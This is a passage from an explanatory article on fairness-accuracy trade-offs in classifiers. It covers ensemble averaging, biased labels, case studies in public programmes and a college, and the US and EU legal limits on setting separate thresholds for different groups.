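Averaging removes error caused by variance, so it helps decision trees, which vary a lot between samples, much more than logistic regression. It narrows the gap between groups only if variance causes more of the worse-off group's errors than of the other group's. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out people who are hard to classify. If the decision trees also classified the 14% of Californian men without a prediction, and got half of them right, accuracy for men would be about 79% rather than 84%.

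The claim that gaps nearly disappear also depends on an unusual way of calculating error rates. In Cooper and colleagues' tables, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to each group's total error, so they are shares of the whole group. The usual false-negative rate is the share of actual high earners whom the model misses. For logistic regression on the Californian data, the tables give a false-negative rate of 11.6% for both white and non-white people, but other figures in the same table imply that 44.3% of white people and 35.7% of non-white people had high incomes. The model therefore missed about 26% of white high earners and 32% of non-white ones, a difference of more than six points even after averaging.

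Averaging models can widen the gaps between groups. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, averaged ten neural networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays. When the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was over 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the demographic parity gap between men and women by the same amount. Some other gaps narrowed slightly, but the largest changes were increases. Averaging helps most where models disagree, and these networks disagreed more about some groups than others. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the averaged scores reduced the gaps and kept the gain in accuracy. A developer who averages models should therefore measure every group's accuracy again, and choose any group thresholds for the averaged model rather than for its members.

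## From an income benchmark to a real decision

A method that reliably does best on ACSIncome can still be the wrong choice for a lender, an employer or a college. Predicting a survey respondent's income has no effect on that person. The survey contains the right answer for everybody, nobody has said which kind of mistake is worse, and respondents have no reason to change their behaviour to suit the classifier. None of this is true when a classifier decides who gets a loan, a job or help.

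### What changes when a prediction becomes a decision

Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, so it can rank methods in the wrong order. The lender described earlier loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Suppose it tests two classifiers on 100 applicants. The first approves 12 bad loans and refuses 6 good customers, so it is 82% accurate. The second approves 6 bad loans and refuses 16 good customers, so it is 78% accurate. If a good loan earns 1 unit of profit, the first classifier's mistakes cost 12 × 6 + 6 = 78 units and the second's cost 6 × 6 + 16 = 52.

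A lender also finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it has refused most applicants from one group, it doesn't know how many of those it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate the group's true-positive rate among applicants. Lowering the threshold for that group would mean lending to the applicants it knows least about.

Decisions can also change the outcomes that developers later use as labels. If a college helps a struggling student and the student graduates, the records show a success. A model trained on those records may predict that similar students will graduate without help.

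These problems remain even when the data come from the right field. The German credit dataset is the third most popular in the survey by Fabris and colleagues. Many papers use it to compare men and women, although its documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from it.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

If the labels are appraisals by managers who underrated one group, as in the earlier hiring example, a model can score well by repeating the managers' mistakes. Blum and Stangl prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can then make a model more accurate about people's true outcomes.

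Suppose an employer has records of 800 past workers from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group had strong CVs. In both groups, 80% of the workers with strong CVs did the job well, as did 20% of the others. The best rule is to select everyone with a strong CV, which is right for 80% of each group. But managers gave poor appraisals to half of the good workers in group B, regardless of their CVs. Only 40% of group B's workers with strong CVs then have a positive label, so the unconstrained model rejects everyone in group B.

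Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejects everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too. The most accurate model that meets the constraint is the best rule. It selects 80% of the recorded good workers in each group (320 of 400 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B).

| Model | Overall accuracy, recorded labels | Group B accuracy, recorded labels | Overall accuracy, true outcomes | Group B accuracy, true outcomes |
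|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79% | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 77% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

The constraint raises overall accuracy by six points and worst-group accuracy by thirty, but when accuracy is measured on the recorded labels, the constraint seems to lower overall accuracy by two points and worst-group accuracy by ten.

The proof requires the following conditions:

- The true base rate is the same in both groups, and the best rule selects the same share of each and is equally accurate for both.
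- The labels in group A are correct, and the only errors in group B are good workers recorded as bad ones.
- Every good worker in group B is equally likely to be mislabelled.
- The model can tell the groups apart and has plenty of data.

The bias must also not be too strong. Write *r* for group B's share of the population, *η* for the error rate of the best rule and *ν* for the share of group B's positives that the records miss. The condition is

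(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0.

For the condition to hold in the example, recorded successes must outnumber recorded failures among all workers with strong CVs, and they do, by 360 to 140. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds unless the records miss every positive. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that in this setting the constraint never recovers the best rule when the condition fails.

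Equalised odds would exclude the best rule here. On the recorded labels, that rule has a false-positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because 40 of its 60 apparent false positives in group B are mislabelled good workers. Demographic parity would work, because the mislabelling does not change how many people have strong CVs, but it can fail if good workers from group B are missing from the records altogether.

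Reweighting can fail when records are both missing and mislabelled. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of the members are truly positive. If two-thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are mislabelled, a quarter of the remaining records still have a positive label, so a developer who compares base rates would see nothing to correct.

The main objection to using these results is that the employer has to know what kind of bias the records contain. The same 1,000 records could be entirely correct, with strong CVs predicting success less well in group B. The constraint would then lower true accuracy from 79% to 77% overall and from 75% to 65% in group B. The employer can't tell the two cases apart from the records alone, but could re-examine some of the recorded failures. In the example, a third of those in group B were good workers, compared with none in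 group A, so a careful review of 50 files from each group would probably reveal the difference.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found both patterns in simulations. They treated the COMPAS labels as true and then corrupted them. When they resampled the data to give both groups the same base rate, fairer models did better on the true labels, although some did worse on the corrupted ones. When they left the base rates unequal, fairer models did worse on the true labels at low levels of corruption and better only when the corruption was severe.

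Labels may be biased in a direction the developer doesn't expect. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses student data in which human annotators had underrated male students, so a correction designed to help female students would have made the bias worse. Biased labels can also hide a growing gap between groups. In an experiment on outlining regions in photographs, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that as label corruption increased, the measured gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

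This argument matters little for the income data if the aim is only to predict income, since a woman who was underpaid did have a low income. It becomes important if someone treats income as a measure of ability.

### Small trade-offs in public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of cases. Three came from their work with public agencies:

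- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach because they were likely to return to jail
- choosing which apartment buildings in San Jose, California, to inspect for safety violations
- finding the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, from about 300,000 a year in the state of San Salvador

The fourth used public data on school crowdfunding projects that might not reach their target.

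They wanted each programme to reach the same share of the people in need in every group, a criterion called equal opportunity. They measured performance by *precision*, the share of those selected who were in need. For each problem, they trained models on past records and used the next period to set how many places each group should get. They then tested that division on a later period, with the total number of places fixed.

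Before the adjustment, the jail model was about 50% more likely to identify white people in need than other people in need, and the largest disparity in the student project was 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and average precision changed by no more than one point in any of the four problems.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 30 of them from one group to another. If the people who lose a place have a 52% chance of being in need and those who gain one have a 48% chance, the programme reaches about one fewer person in need, and precision falls by 0.2 percentage points. If the model predicts poorly for the second group and the people who gain a place have only a 20% chance of being in need, the programme reaches about ten fewer, and precision falls by 1.9 points. Rodolfa and colleagues similarly suggest that trade-offs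 may be larger where the features predict less well for one group, or where a programme has many more places.

They also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. This did not improve results and was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the jail data, probably because the model that scores best on a small group often does so partly by luck.

These tests used historical records, so they show whom each programme would have reached, but not whether its help would have worked. They also do not include each group's accuracy. Still, they are good evidence that equal opportunity can be achieved with very little loss when places are few and the model ranks people well in every group.

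Better data can sometimes remove the trade-off. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million US property sales. Local assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. In simulated assessments, adding information about each property usually made valuations more accurate, and when it did, the tax almost always became fairer too. Valuing homes is a different task from classification, and the fairness measure compares cheap homes with expensive ones, but the result still supports looking for better features before imposing a fairness constraint, as the analysis of noise, bias and variance suggested.

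### A college that cannot change its model

Many organisations buy their models and can adjust only the output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation at a college in Ontario, Canada, where software flags new students who may not finish their programme. They could not experiment on the supplier's model, so they trained a substitute on the college's records of 168,550 students and tested six ways of adjusting its predictions.

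The table shows two of the methods, applied to gender. MBS changes predictions until successful students in every group are about equally likely to avoid a flag. GBCP sets a separate threshold for each group so that it flags about half of every group.

| Method | Women flagged | Men flagged | Struggling women missed | Struggling men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.2% | 23.0% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
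| MBS | 3.7% | 8.6% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| GBCP | 50.9% | 52.4% | 12.1% | 11.8% |

MBS nearly closed the gap it was designed to reduce, but a college using it would have missed most of the students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the reported measure improves while the students are worse off.

Much of the damage probably came from adjusting for a very small group. Before the adjustment, the gap was only 3.5 points between women and men, but 30 points between women and students of unknown gender. The test data included 42 students of unknown gender, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. MBS changed 4,842 predictions, probably in large part to match a rate estimated from about 18 people.

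GBCP found far more struggling students, but only by flagging half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. This workload is partly due to the 50% target, which McConvey and colleagues chose. A target of 18% would have stayed within the college's usual range of 8% to 25%.

Two other methods helped the wrong group because they were set up to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When the methods compared international and domestic students, the smallest group was international students. The model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones, and both methods widened this gap from 16 points to about 20. With one of them, the share of struggling international students that the model missed also rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

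These results do not contradict those of Rodolfa and colleagues, who fixed the number of places and divided them between the groups, because none of the six methods at the college did that. The study also covers only one college, and adjusting the output cannot fix the problems with its labels. The labels count a transfer to another college as a failure, and the records do not show which students had already received help.

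### Missing group data and legal limits

Defrance and colleagues note that organisations often cannot obtain the group data that separate thresholds require. The Ontario college knew for only 47% of students whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues could not compare results on that basis. The college's data also had a single category for non-binary students and people who had not stated their gender. Missing group data can change which method an auditor recommends, as the repeated audits showed.

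Separate thresholds may also be illegal. In US lending, they remain a serious legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a group. Lenders therefore face less federal pressure to narrow gaps. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, the rule is likely to face lawsuits, and states such as California keep strict rules of their own. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, which probably covers many scoring models.

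An amendment to the European Union's AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper explains that the Act's new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. For example, providers of high-risk systems must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. This permission does not settle whether an employer or lender may apply different thresholds to different groups, which also depends on equality law.

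### The local evidence a deployer needs

A benchmark ranking can help an organisation choose two or three methods to try. Before relying on one of them, the organisation should repeat the comparison on its own records, since results vary by location. It should train on earlier cases and test on later ones, using the number of places it can actually offer and the actual harm from each kind of mistake.

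The organisation also needs evidence that the labels are sound. It can check a random sample of recorded successes and failures from each group against better information. A lender can learn about the people it usually refuses by approving a random sample of those just below the threshold. For the lender in the example, a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying loses, on average, 0.4 times the profit on a good loan. Approving 500 such loans would therefore be expected to lose as much as 200 good loans earn.

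The organisation should next run the chosen model on new cases, without letting it affect any decision, and compare its predictions with what happens. This shows how often group data are missing and whether the number of people selected is manageable. If the purpose is to offer help, the organisation should also test whether the help works, for example by offering it at random to some people near the threshold. It should record who receives help, so that whoever trains the next model can distinguish students who didn't need an adviser from those who succeeded because they had one.
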